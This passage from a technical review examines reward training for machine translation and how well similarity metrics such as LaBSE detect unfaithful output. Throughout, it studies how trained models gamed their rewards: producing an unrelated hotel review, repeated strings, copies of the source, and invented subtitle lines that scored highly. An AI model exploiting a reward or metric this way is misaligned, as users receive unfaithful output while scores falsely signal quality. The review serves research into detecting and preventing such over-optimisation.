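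The results were less reassuring for Japanese, where training changed the translations most. BLEU dropped from 28.8 to 20.8, and judges found the new translation less adequate in 29% of comparisons and more adequate in 26%. With only 50 sentences per comparison, that difference is too small to establish a decline, but the judgments don't show an improvement to match the large rise in BLEURT either.

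The two studies used different versions of BLEURT and different training losses, so translation direction is not the only possible explanation for their different outcomes. But *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* used the same version and method in every direction, so a metric that is safe to optimise for one target language may be unsafe for another.

### Adding word-level training or a second metric

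The same paper tried two remedies on the English–German model. The first mixes minimum risk training with ordinary translation training, which raises the probability of each word of the reference:

L = λ L_MRT + (1 − λ) L_NLL

L_MRT is the expected loss under the metric, L_NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the reference, and λ sets the balance between them. The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where the learned metrics improved and the other metrics held steady. The second term falls only when the model assigns the reference a higher probability, so producing an unrelated hotel review does not reduce it. This remedy needs a reference for every training sentence, so it cannot be used where only source text exists.

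The second remedy is to reward a combination of metrics. In the paper, one run paired BLEURT with COMET, and another paired it with BERTScore, which compares the word embeddings of a translation with those of the reference. Both pairs stopped the collapse. Rewarding BLEURT and COMET together raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

To check that the repeated sentences had gone, the paper measured the entropy of the outputs, which falls when a few sentences recur. For 3,003 different sentences, the entropy is log₂ 3003, or 11.55 bits. The outputs of the model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 96 sentences. Both combinations restored the full 11.55 bits.

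Combining BLEURT with BERTScore resembles combining a quality estimator with semantic similarity, except that BERTScore compares the translation with a reference, not the source. The combination works because the hotel review scores well through a flaw in BLEURT that BERTScore does not have. It can fail when the two metrics are related, because both may reward the same error, as the COMET-22 results from He show. The paper acknowledges a similar limit to its own method, which finds a metric's defects by comparing it with other metrics and so cannot find defects that all of them share.

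### Invented content in subtitles

A later case involves a reward model built for one task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, worked on Chinese video subtitles at Bilibili, a Chinese video company. The speech is informal, and good translations are often free. They had GPT-4o, then a leading general model, translate the subtitles into English, and did the same with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model they wanted to improve. A reward model then learned to prefer GPT-4o's version. For a strong translation s and a weak one w, with rewards r(s) and r(w), the estimated probability that s is better is

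Q = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + exp(r(w)))

and training minimises −log Q, which widens the gap between the two rewards.

The reward model picked the strong translation 99.5% of the time. When Qwen was trained against it with GRPO, the reward rose steadily, but the translations were worse than those of a Qwen model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations. The GRPO-trained model added content that was not in the source. Translation lengths were not significantly abnormal, so a length check like the one in RAFT+ might have missed the problem. When GPT-4o judged the translations, the gap between the GRPO-trained model and the strong translations first narrowed and then widened, as usually happens with over-optimisation.

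Li and colleagues attribute the reward model's near-perfect accuracy to the uniformity of their data, and its later failure to a shift in Qwen's outputs. The weak translations in the reward model's training data came only from the original Qwen, and as Qwen changed, its outputs became unlike anything in that data. A KL penalty might have limited the shift, but Li's team had switched it off. The reward model could also have told GPT-4o's writing from Qwen's by style, without checking facts against the source, so its 99.5% accuracy is weak evidence that it could recognise invented content.

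Their remedy is to keep retraining the reward model. A round of RIVAL has four steps:

1. The current translation model translates a set of subtitles.
2. The method pairs these translations with GPT-4o's and discards pairs that are too similar to be useful.
3. The reward model trains to score GPT-4o's versions higher, with some outputs from earlier rounds mixed in.
4. The translation model trains with GRPO against the updated reward model.

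The approach is adversarial because the reward model is trained to widen the gap between the two sets of translations, while the translation model is trained to close it. If the translation model learns to produce invented lines that earn a high reward, those lines enter the next round's training data as examples of weak translation.

The table shows the subtitle results. GPT-4o graded accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4.

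| Model | Accuracy | COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Qwen trained to imitate GPT-4o | 2.97 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 66.49 |

After one update of the reward model, the results surpassed those from imitation. In the third round, accuracy fell again while the COMET-Kiwi score kept rising, so a developer relying on that score would have chosen the worse model. Li's team concluded that preferences alone did not constrain training enough, and later had the reward model predict BLEU as well.

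A more basic problem with the accuracy scores is that GPT-4o was told not to deduct points for additions that are logically reasonable. Invented content that fits the scene could therefore get full marks, so the higher scores cannot show that the model stopped inventing content. GPT-4o also graded each translation using its own translation as the reference, which may favour a model trained to resemble it. The results support a general improvement in quality, but they don't establish whether RIVAL fixed the problem it was designed to address.

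### Which failures were fluent but unfaithful

Sorted by the four kinds of failure, the cases are quite different from one another.

| Training run | What the model produced | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, NLLB on low-resource pairs | Text in the wrong language | Off-target output |
| He and colleagues, plain RAFT | Translations that were too long or too short | Over- or under-translation |
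| *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, BLEURT as reward | A hotel review for unrelated sources | Fluent but unfaithful text |
| *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, BARTScore as reward | Strings of "Mallorca!" | Degenerate repetition |
| Li and colleagues, fixed reward model | Subtitles with invented content | Over-translation |
| Liu and colleagues, quality estimator alone | Copies of the source | Off-target output |

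Only one of the six, the hotel review, is strictly fluent but unfaithful. It is an extreme case, a detached hallucination, and even its fluency is imperfect because it contains "hilfehilfsbereit", a garbled form of the German word for "helpful". The invented subtitles are the next closest. They are in the right language and of normal length, but the fault is in what the model added, and the rest of a translation may be accurate.

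This count probably reflects which failures are easy to notice as well as which are common. If a model starts producing German, or text about hotels for a third of a test set, almost any other metric or a short look at the outputs will reveal it. Those checks would miss a model that gradually learned to prefer smoother but slightly wrong words, and none of these studies had bilingual readers look for that change during training.

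Of the two cases that matter most for a similarity reward, a hotel review is easier to detect. It has nothing to do with most of the sentences it replaced, so even a rough measure of meaning should give it a low score. An invented line in an otherwise accurate subtitle changes only part of the meaning, so detecting it requires a much finer comparison of the two texts.

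## Tests of sentence similarity as a detector of unfaithful translations

Researchers can test a similarity score without training a translation model against it, by checking whether it gives its lowest scores to translations that people have judged unfaithful. In the best-known test, LaBSE detected severe hallucinations far more reliably than the quality estimator COMET-QE. Later tests show a smaller and less consistent advantage, and many less severe errors hardly change the similarity score.

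### How LaBSE learns to match translations

LaBSE encodes the source and the translation separately, a design called a dual encoder. The two encoders share all their parameters, so the same 12-layer network encodes both sentences.

The encoder learns from a translation-ranking task. Feng and colleagues gathered 6 billion translation pairs from web pages and trained on batches of 4,096 pairs. For each source sentence, the true translation competes with the 4,095 other target sentences in the batch. *LEALLA* (2023), a later paper on smaller encoders, gives the loss for a source xᵢ and its translation yᵢ as

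L(xᵢ, yᵢ) = −log [ exp(φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − m) / ( exp(φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − m) + Σₙ≠ᵢ exp(φ(xᵢ, yₙ)) ) ]

where φ is the dot product of two sentence vectors and m is a fixed margin. The loss falls when the true translation's score rises or a competitor's score drops. The full loss adds the same expression in the other direction, with each translation looking for its source.

This use of m is called additive margin softmax, and LaBSE takes it from *Improving Multilingual Sentence Embedding using Bi-directional Dual Encoder with Additive Margin Softmax* (2019). Suppose the true translation scores 0.1 higher than its nearest competitor. The ranking is already right, but subtracting LaBSE's margin of 0.3 from the true translation's score puts it 0.2 behind, so training keeps widening the gap between their scores. In a test of finding translations among United Nations sentences, models trained without a margin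 were right about 60% of the time, while the finished LaBSE was right 89.5% of the time.

Unlike regression on human ratings, the ranking task rewards a model only for finding a correspondence between the two texts. Every competitor is a translation of some other sentence, so it is on average as fluent as the right answer, and the model cannot use fluency to identify the true translation. It cannot use the difficulty of the source either, because that is the same for all candidates. A quality estimator's training data rarely includes fluent sentences unrelated to their source, while LaBSE's training included thousands of them for each of about 200 million examples. Behnke's extra training task, in which an estimator learned to tell genuine sentence pairs from shuffled ones, applied the same idea on a much smaller scale.

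The same design has a weakness, because the competing sentences are chosen at random. "The best food in the world is Portuguese" competes mostly with sentences about other subjects. "The worst food in the world is Portuguese" would also score higher than nearly all of those, so training does little to place the two far apart. Feng's team also tried adding hard negatives, wrong sentences chosen for their similarity to the right one, but found no further gain and left them out.

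### The German–English test

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used 3,415 German–English translations that professionals had annotated. An earlier team had translated 1.8 million sentences with a standard model and selected these using ten methods for detecting suspicious output. The annotators found 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less severe errors, and judged the rest correct. The hallucinations were fully detached (the source supports none of the content), strongly detached (a large part is unsupported) or oscillatory (the translation contains erroneous repetition).

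The main measure is precision at 90% recall. If a reader checks translations from worst score to best until they have found 90% of the hallucinations, precision is the share of the checked translations that are hallucinations. For all 323 hallucinations, the reader has to find about 291. That would mean checking about 1,120 translations in LaBSE's order, about 2,050 in COMET-QE's order, and about 3,070 in random order.

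The table also gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen translation with a hallucination gets a worse score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9% | 98.5 | 70.3% |
| Entailment model | 90.9 | 24.1% | 98.7 | 60.4% |
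| Source contribution (ALTI) | 84.9 | 12.5% | 98.7 | 67.4% |
| The translation model's own probability | 83.0 | 13.9% | 93.5 | 31.0% |
| LASER | 79.4 | 14.4% | 91.2 | 20.8% |
| COMET, with a reference | 83.4 | 19.2% | 87.7 | 12.6% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2% | 66.1 | 6.0% |

About 70% of the translations that LaBSE flagged were fully detached hallucinations, compared with about 6% for COMET-QE and 12.6% for COMET, even though COMET had a human reference to compare with. COMET-QE's scores did not separate hallucinations from milder errors.

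LASER is also a cross-lingual encoder and uses the same cosine score, so embeddings alone are not enough. Dale and colleagues attribute the gap between LASER and LaBSE to training. LASER's encoders learn to give translations similar vectors, while LaBSE's must also rank the right translation above wrong ones. They add that this ranking encourages LaBSE to order translations by error severity. LaBSE did rank full hallucinations lowest, then partial ones, then everything else. Its loss contains no graded errors, so this order is a by-product of the training.

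The entailment model estimates whether one sentence must be true if another is. Dale's team multiplied the probability that the source entails the translation by the probability that the translation entails the source. An invented clause should lower the first probability, and an omission should lower the second. This method did nearly as well as LaBSE, although the entailment model wasn't built for translation. But its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which would make it a coarse reward. ALTI uses the translation model's internals to measure how much each output word depends on the source. It did very well on translations fully detached from the source, but across all hallucinations it did only about as well as the translation model's own probability.

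The way the earlier team chose the sample probably exaggerates LaBSE's lead. The ten selection methods included COMET-QE but not LaBSE, so the sample likely contains many harmless translations that COMET-QE had scored too low, but none chosen because LaBSE had scored them too low.

### Choosing among ten translations

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to reward training, because it used the scores to choose translations. The researchers took 200 source sentences, most of which the model had mistranslated. For each one, they generated ten new translations by randomly switching off parts of the network, then selected the translation that each method scored highest. Three annotators judged the selected translations without knowing which method each one came from.

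| Translation chosen by | Correct | Other error | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's default | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| COMET-QE | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| ALTI | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| LaBSE | 56% | 28% | 16% |

LaBSE left significantly fewer hallucinations than COMET-QE, but the two did not differ significantly in how many correct translations they chose, so much of LaBSE's gain came from replacing hallucinations with lesser errors. In an automatic evaluation with COMET, LaBSE's choices scored higher when the original translation was a hallucination (−0.07 against −0.21 for the fully detached ones), and COMET-QE's scored higher when it had a milder fault (−0.14 against −0.26). COMET is closely related to COMET-QE and may favour it, but the results support using both scores, since each handled a different kind of error better.

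### Newer estimators and more languages

COMET-Kiwi is a much better detector than COMET-QE, which dates from 2020. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024) reports an AUC of 87.0 for COMET-Kiwi and 91.7 for LaBSE. LaBSE's score matches the one above, so the data are apparently the same. If so, COMET-Kiwi closed more than three quarters of the gap between COMET-QE and LaBSE. However, it still wrongly flagged 35.2% of the translations without hallucinations, compared with 26.9% for LaBSE.

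The advantage also depends on language. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 2,865 NLLB-200 translations in 18 translation directions. Professional translators marked each hallucination and omission as small, partial or full. The researchers used LaBSE, LASER, the entailment model and COMET-QE to help select the translations, so the selection should favour LaBSE less than it did in the German–English data. A detector's score is the share of pairs of translations with different severity labels that it ranks correctly, which equals the AUC when there are two labels.

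| Detector | German–English data | HalOmi, average of 18 directions |
|---|---|---|
| The translation model's own probability | 83 | 79 |
| LaBSE | 92 | 78 |
| COMET-QE | 70 | 75 |
| LASER | 79 | 75 |
| ALTI | 85 | 74 |
| Entailment model | 91 | 67 |

LaBSE's lead over COMET-QE shrank from 22 points to 3. Results also differed greatly between languages, which the average doesn't show. When a detector had to find both omissions and hallucinations, LaBSE led COMET-QE by 83 to 71 in the ten high-resource translation directions, but only by 67 to 63 in the six low-resource ones.

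In *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024), LaBSE's average score for detecting hallucinations was 89 in high-resource translation directions and 66 in low-resource ones. It scored 95 for German to English, but 57 for Kashmiri to English and 56 for both Manipuri to English and English to Yoruba, which is barely better than chance. A similarity reward may therefore offer the least protection in languages with few human translations, where reference-free training is most attractive.

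The strongest detector on HalOmi, BLASER-QE, combined the two approaches by training on sentence embeddings of about 123,000 translations with human ratings. It matched LaBSE's score of 89 in the high-resource directions and reached 79 in the low-resource ones. Training on human ratings can therefore produce a good hallucination detector when the model starts from sentence embeddings that already cover many languages.

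### Small changes of meaning

Most mistranslations are not hallucinations, and in the German–English data LaBSE's scores for the milder errors largely overlapped with its scores for correct translations. The English–Spanish examples in *HalOmi* show how little a local error can change a similarity score.

| English source | Spanish translation | LaBSE score |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about the Speaker of the House | Adds "of Representatives" | 0.96 |
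| A sentence about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | Correct | 0.95 |
| A sentence about the design of televisions | Omits "in a way" | 0.89 |
| Two sentences about a tomb | Omits the second sentence | 0.79 |
| "Bye," | Adds "amigo" | 0.63 |
| ":::Jeez." | "Dios mío.", which is correct | 0.48 |

Some of these changes are harmless. For example, the annotators marked the extra words in "House of Representatives" as a hallucination, although that is what the source means. But a translation that left out a whole sentence scored 0.79, while a correct translation of a slang exclamation scored 0.48, so no single threshold could accept the correct translation and reject the incomplete one.

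GRPO avoids part of this problem because it compares translations of the same source. The score of 0.48 for "Dios mío" does no harm if the other translations of "Jeez" score lower, whereas a fixed cut-off above 0.48 would reject it regardless. Similarity scores also vary between languages. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a separate threshold for each translation direction. It uses embedding similarity to check that two sentences belong together, and a separate estimator to judge translation quality. Its experiments cover four newer encoders but not LaBSE.

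Early evidence indicated that LaBSE is weak at fine distinctions. A standard English test uses human ratings, from 0 to 5, of how similar two sentences are in meaning. LaBSE's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the five other encoders that had not been tuned for the test. Feng and colleagues suspected that training on translation pairs had made LaBSE good at recognising equivalent meanings but not at judging degrees of overlap.

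Changed names, numbers and opposites are a harder test, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, reported results for Sinhala to English, a pair that HalOmi does not cover. They damaged correct English translations by five methods:

- replacing a name or date with another of the same kind
- changing a whole number
- replacing a word with its antonym
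- exchanging the subject and object of a verb
- rewriting the sentence with a language model set to choose unlikely words.

Many sentences received two kinds of damage. On a test set with about equal numbers of damaged and intact translations, LaBSE's AUC was 88.2. The translation model's own probability did about as well, at 88.0, and a detector trained on the same kinds of damage reached 97.2.

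LaBSE's AUC of 88.2 is better than its ranking task would suggest, but it is hard to interpret because it covers the whole mixture of damaged sentences. LaBSE might have caught the rewritten sentences and missed most of the changed numbers, which made up only about 3% of the damaged sentences. Some of the damage was also visible without the source, since a detector that Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained on the English alone reached an AUC of 85.0. The result of 97.2 is limited too, because that detector was trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test.

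The trained detector shows that single-word errors can be detected. Antonyms and changed numbers were the easiest for it to detect, and swapped subjects and objects were the hardest, because every word still has a counterpart in the source. When the researchers paired the test sentences with the wrong sources, the detector's AUC fell to 54, so it was comparing the two texts. Unlike LaBSE, it processes both sentences together and can match a number in one with a number in the other.

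Results for Czech are less encouraging. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (Barančíková and Bojar, 2025) tested LaBSE and other encoders on sets of three Czech sentences: an original, a paraphrase in quite different words, and a version that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. A good encoder should place the paraphrase closer to the original, but none did so more often than random vectors. The same was true when the altered version changed what was possible or forbidden. These cases were designed to be difficult, and the comparison was within one language. But a translation with one wrong word poses the same difficulty, because it matches its source almost everywhere and still differs in meaning.

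Barančíková and Bojar also compared human ratings of English–Czech machine translations from two WMT competitions with the LaBSE cosine between source and translation. The correlation was 0.03 in one year and 0.06 in the other. COMET-Kiwi's correlations with ratings of individual translations were 0.67 and 0.49. LaBSE's cosines did clearly separate matching sentences from unrelated ones, averaging about 0.89 between a source and its human translation and 0.31 between randomly paired sentences.

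The near-zero correlations probably understate what the score can contribute in GRPO. They pool translations of different source sentences, so cases like "Jeez" add noise, and the ratings also reflect fluency. LaBSE's main strength is detecting translations that are completely unrelated to the source, but competition systems produce few of these, so it hardly affected the correlations. Even so, a developer could not expect LaBSE alone to choose the better of two reasonable translations.

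Part of the loss comes from compressing a sentence into one vector. When Barančíková and Bojar trained LaBSE further on human ratings and replaced the cosine with a small network, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.40. Huang, Ghaddar and their team instead used the vectors that LaBSE computes for individual words. Their method matches each word with a word in the other sentence, or with an artificial "null" word if nothing fits, and then counts the unmatched words. On HalOmi, it scored 79 for detecting omissions and 79 for detecting hallucinations, compared with 72 and 78 for the ordinary LaBSE cosine.

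Word matching also distinguishes additions from omissions, which cosine similarity may not. The cosine is symmetric, so adding a clause may give the same score as omitting one. In the tests of Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, hallucinations and omissions got similar LaBSE scores. Unmatched words in the translation point to an addition, and unmatched words in the source point to an omission. This distinction matters less for a reward than for a diagnosis, because both errors should lower the reward.

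### Why a copy gets full marks

A verbatim copy of the source earns a perfect similarity score because the encoder returns the same vector u for both texts:

cos(u, u) = (u · u) / (‖u‖ ‖u‖) = ‖u‖² / ‖u‖² = 1

This holds for any deterministic encoder because the formula does not depend on the language the user asked for. The flaw is in the reward, so a better encoder would not fix it.

A copy of the source scores 1, but a real translation rarely does. The human translations in the Czech study averaged 0.89, so a copy would normally score higher than even a very good translation. If similarity were the only reward and a GRPO group contained one copy and seven translations that all scored 0.89, the copy's advantage would be about 2.6 and each translation's about −0.4, so training would favour copying.

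Partial copying may also be rewarded, since a sentence with some words left untranslated should still be similar in meaning to its source. Training runs have produced both copies and sentences that mix languages. Language identification can catch a complete copy, but it is less reliable when only a few words are foreign.

Copying the source is sometimes correct. HalOmi includes the one-word source "Kemet.", an ancient name for Egypt, and "Kemet." is also a correct Spanish translation. A rule against all copying would reject that translation. Names, numbers and web addresses present the same problem, so a filter has to allow for sources that contain nothing to translate.

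### From natural errors to trained ones

The errors in these tests came either from models not trained against LaBSE or from deliberate edits. Training against LaBSE would produce a different mix of errors, with a growing share that LaBSE scores too highly.

*HalOmi* shows that detectors can perform differently depending on how the errors arose. Dale's team also produced artificial hallucinations by weakening the connection between the source and the output inside NLLB-200. The model's own probability was the best of the earlier detectors on natural hallucinations, scoring 79, but it fell to 72 on the artificial ones. ALTI rose from 74 to 83 and LaBSE from 78 to 82, while COMET-QE fell from 75 to 71. However, weakening the source connection makes a model less faithful in general and does not steer it towards texts that LaBSE scores too highly.

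The kind of model matters too. Both of Dale's datasets came from dedicated translation systems, while recent reward training often starts from a general language model. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) compared dedicated systems with ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, by making small changes to the source, such as spelling mistakes. ChatGPT often failed by producing text in the wrong language, adding excess text or refusing to translate. It produced none of the repeated characters that were common in the dedicated systems' failures. A similarity score should be low for a refusal but may be high for a good translation into the wrong language.

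The static tests suggest that a similarity reward would deter some failures of reward training better than others. An unrelated hotel review should score close to the 0.31 found for randomly paired sentences, far below a real translation, so the reward would strongly discourage it. A plausible extra line in a subtitle might lower similarity by only a few hundredths. If the extra line raises the quality estimator's score by more than that, the combined reward is still higher with the invented line.

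Of these experiments, choosing among ten translations is the closest to reward training, but the translation model stayed fixed. An unfaithful translation that LaBSE scored highly could be chosen only if it was among the ten the model had produced. In reward training, scoring such a translation highly makes the model more likely to produce it in the next round.

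## Training runs that rely on semantic similarity for faithfulness

A few teams have trained translation models with no quality estimator in the reward, relying on embedding similarity or on recovery of the source text to keep translations faithful. Their models mostly improved, but some began to repeat words or mix languages. Every team that used embedding similarity added at least one other term to the reward.

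Two of the rewards compare the translation with a reference. The others compare the source with a back-translation of the output. None directly computes the cosine similarity between source and translation, as a LaBSE reward would.

### Similarity to a reference, and the repetition problem

An early example is SIMILE, a reward introduced in *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019). An encoder represents an English sentence as the average of its word-piece vectors, and the reward is based on the cosine between the averages for the translation and the reference. The encoder was trained on 16.8 million pairs of English paraphrases. For each pair, training also lowered the similarity to the closest other sentence in a large batch, which is harder to tell from a paraphrase than the random sentences used in LaBSE's training.

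When the team rewarded similarity alone, nothing stopped the model from writing long sentences that repeated words. A sentence written twice has the same average vector as the sentence written once, so the cosine does not change. The team therefore added a length penalty, LP:

SIMILE = LP^0.25 × cos(reference, translation), with LP = exp(1 − longer / shorter)

Here "longer" and "shorter" are the lengths of the two texts. If the model writes the reference twice, LP is 0.37 and the reward drops from 1 to 0.78. The penalty applies to outputs that are too short as well as too long because an earlier version, which penalised only excess length, favoured short sentences.

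Averaging also ignores word order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have a cosine similarity of 1 and the same length, so SIMILE scores them as identical. The team combined minimum risk training on SIMILE with ordinary translation training, which favours the reference's word order and so gives some protection against such swaps.

The models translated four languages into English. Translators then rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the information in the reference.

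| Source language | Ordinary training | BLEU as reward | SIMILE as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

SIMILE had the highest rating for three languages, but it was significantly better than ordinary training only for Russian. All the models were weak, since a rating of 1 means the translation gets the topic right but the meaning wrong.

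For Turkish, SIMILE raised similarity from 66.0 to 67.8 and BLEU from 14.5 to 15.5, but the human rating fell significantly. Wieting and colleagues found that repetition was a serious problem in the Turkish output, despite the length penalty. They suspect that the reward works only when the model already translates reasonably well, and the Turkish model had the lowest BLEU score before reward training.

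Where the reference was "Prof. Dr. Caglar continued:", the SIMILE-trained model wrote "There are no Dr. Caglar," which keeps the name but not the meaning. The translators rated this output 0. Including the name may have helped the similarity score, because names and other rare words tend to have a large influence on averaged embeddings.

### A thresholded reward for Tibetan

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compared outputs with references, but used GRPO and a cross-lingual encoder. The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small general language model, on 5,000 Tibetan–Chinese sentence pairs. They then trained it with GRPO on about 90,000 more, with eight candidates per sentence. The reward encoder was CINO, a model for Chinese minority languages, which they trained further on Tibetan–Chinese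 pairs.

If s is the cosine between the output and the reference, the similarity reward is

R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold τ corresponds to the basic level of adequacy the model reached after the first fine-tuning. With τ at 0.5, for example, similarities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 become rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The threshold stops training from reinforcing small differences between bad translations. If all eight candidates fall below it, the model learns nothing from the similarity term.

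The full reward adds a check of the output's script:

R = 1.5 R_sim + R_lang

R_lang is 1 if the output keeps to one language and 0 if it mixes languages. The paper calls this a hard constraint, but the reward is a weighted sum, so a mixed-language output still gets a higher reward than a single-language one if its R_sim is more than 0.67 higher.

GRPO raised average similarity from 0.559 to 0.716 and BLEU from 39.5 to 45.2. The paper names no embedding model besides the reward encoder, so that encoder was apparently also used to measure similarity. The similarity gain therefore shows that training raised the reward, but it is weak evidence of better translation. The BLEU gain is better evidence because BLEU was not part of the reward.

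Ordinary fine-tuning on all the same sentence pairs did better still, with a similarity of 0.828 and a BLEU score of 60.1. GPT-5.2, judging with the source but no reference, preferred the fine-tuned model's translations in 59.2% of comparisons and the GRPO model's in 33.5%. GRPO's advantage was that it preserved more of the model's existing abilities. The GRPO model scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 for the fine-tuned model.

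The team also trained models with other combinations of rewards and reported only their similarity scores.

| Reward | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity | 0.231 |

Without the language check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the multilingual encoder, which can give mixed text a high reward. That explanation seems incomplete, because the mixed outputs should then have kept a high similarity, but the score ended far below the 0.559 from before reward training. The run seems to have broken down more generally, and the paper includes too little of the output to explain why.

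The ablation includes no run with embedding similarity alone. It also cannot show that embedding similarity is a better reward than BLEU, because a model trained on embedding similarity has an advantage when scored on it.

### Back-translation as a check on meaning

Back-translation removes the need for a reference translation. A second translation step turns the output back into the source language, and the reward is based on how similar the result is to the original. Similarity is easier to measure this way because both texts are in the same language.

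Researchers in the 2000s advised against using round-trip translation to judge translations, partly because BLEU scores for the round trip agreed poorly with translation quality. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, argue that BLEU was much of the problem. In one of their examples, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." The meaning had survived, but BLEU ranked the sentence near the bottom of 1,997, while an embedding score ranked it in the middle.

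For 22 English–German systems, with Google's system translating back, the embedding score's correlation with human ratings was 0.94, compared with 0.80 for BLEU. With a much weaker back-translator, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.51, so the embedding score also depended less on the back-translator's quality. Results varied by language, and the correlation for English to Chinese was only 0.26. These correlations are for whole systems, and a score that ranks systems well may still rank two translations of one sentence badly.

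A back-translator can also hide an error by repairing it. Moon and colleagues give the example of a system that shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", which the back-translator expands back to "Kim Jong Un". The round trip looks perfect even though the translation lost part of the name.

Another problem is copying, where a system does well on a round trip by leaving words untranslated. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) note that older statistical systems could do this, and that modern systems do it much less. In their own tests, round-trip scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with user ratings, though across only six models. They also warn that awkward phrasing or the wrong level of formality may disappear when the text is translated back. None of the models they tested had been trained to do well on a round trip,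 and such training could bring copying back.

### HOMURA: a frozen back-translator and a judge of fluency

*HOMURA* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes from Bilibili, the company behind the RIVAL experiments, and uses back-translation in a reward for short subtitles. Language models tend to translate Chinese speech into text that takes too long to say, and a model rewarded only for brevity could leave things out.

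HOMURA trains Qwen3-8B with GRPO to translate Chinese into English, German or Spanish. Its reward has three parts:

- **Length.** The reward is highest when the number of syllables in the translation, divided by the number in the source, falls in a target range. For English the range is 0.8 to 0.9.
- **Meaning.** DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that stays frozen during training, translates the output back into Chinese. A small embedding model then computes the cosine between this text and the source, and the reward clips the result to between 0 and 0.8.
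- **Fluency.** DeepSeek-V3 also judges whether the translation is grammatical and readable, and gives it 1 or 0.

The fluency judge is there because heavy compression tends to produce telegraphic text, from which a good back-translator could still recover the meaning. Freezing the back-translator prevents it from adapting to the trained model's mistakes.

Cui's team clipped the cosine similarity to stabilise training. Raising similarity above the upper limit of 0.8 does not increase the reward, so a concise paraphrase can score as high as a literal translation. But an error that leaves similarity above 0.8 does not lower the reward either, and a single wrong name or number may well be such an error.

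Clipping the similarity score at 0.8 also removes the advantage a copy of the Chinese source would have on meaning. The back-translator should return a copy almost unchanged, with a cosine near 1, but clipping reduces this to 0.8, the same as for a good translation. Copies then have to be penalized by the other reward terms. For English, the length reward would do this, because a copy has a syllable ratio of 1, which is outside the target range. The German and Spanish ranges both include 1, which leaves only the fluency judge. The paper lists language consistency among the judge's criteria, but the printed prompt limits the judge to grammar and readability.

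The table compares this version of HOMURA with larger models on Chinese-to-English translation. Human evaluators rated accuracy and completeness out of 5.

| System | Syllable ratio | Within target range | COMET-Kiwi | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no length limit | 1.41 | 22.6% | 0.748 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5, told to be brief | 0.94 | 53.6% | 0.705 | 4.42 | 4.87 |
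| GPT-5, best of several lengths | 0.89 | 67.2% | 0.673 | 4.71 | 4.80 |
| HOMURA | 0.81 | 86.3% | 0.700 | 4.91 | 4.83 |

HOMURA's translations were the shortest and nearly as accurate as those written without a limit. Although training had no KL penalty, the human ratings show no sign of collapse. Of these runs, this one gives the best evidence that a similarity reward can preserve meaning while another reward works against it.

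The team also removed the target range and rewarded the model for making translations as short as possible. The model settled at a syllable ratio of 0.485, where 81.1% of back-translations kept all the core content of the source, compared with 91.4% at a ratio of 0.81. The reward for quality therefore stopped the model from shortening indefinitely, but only after more sentences had lost content. The measure of core content relies on back-translation and embeddings, so it may miss the same errors as the reward.

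Cui and colleagues did not train a version without the back-translation term or without the fluency judge, so their results support the combination but cannot show how much each part contributed. Embedding similarity is not essential to the method. A second version of HOMURA replaced both terms with a trained judge that reasons about a back-translation in words, and human raters scored it almost the same as the first (4.85 for accuracy and 4.93 for completeness).

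### Rewarding reconstruction of the source

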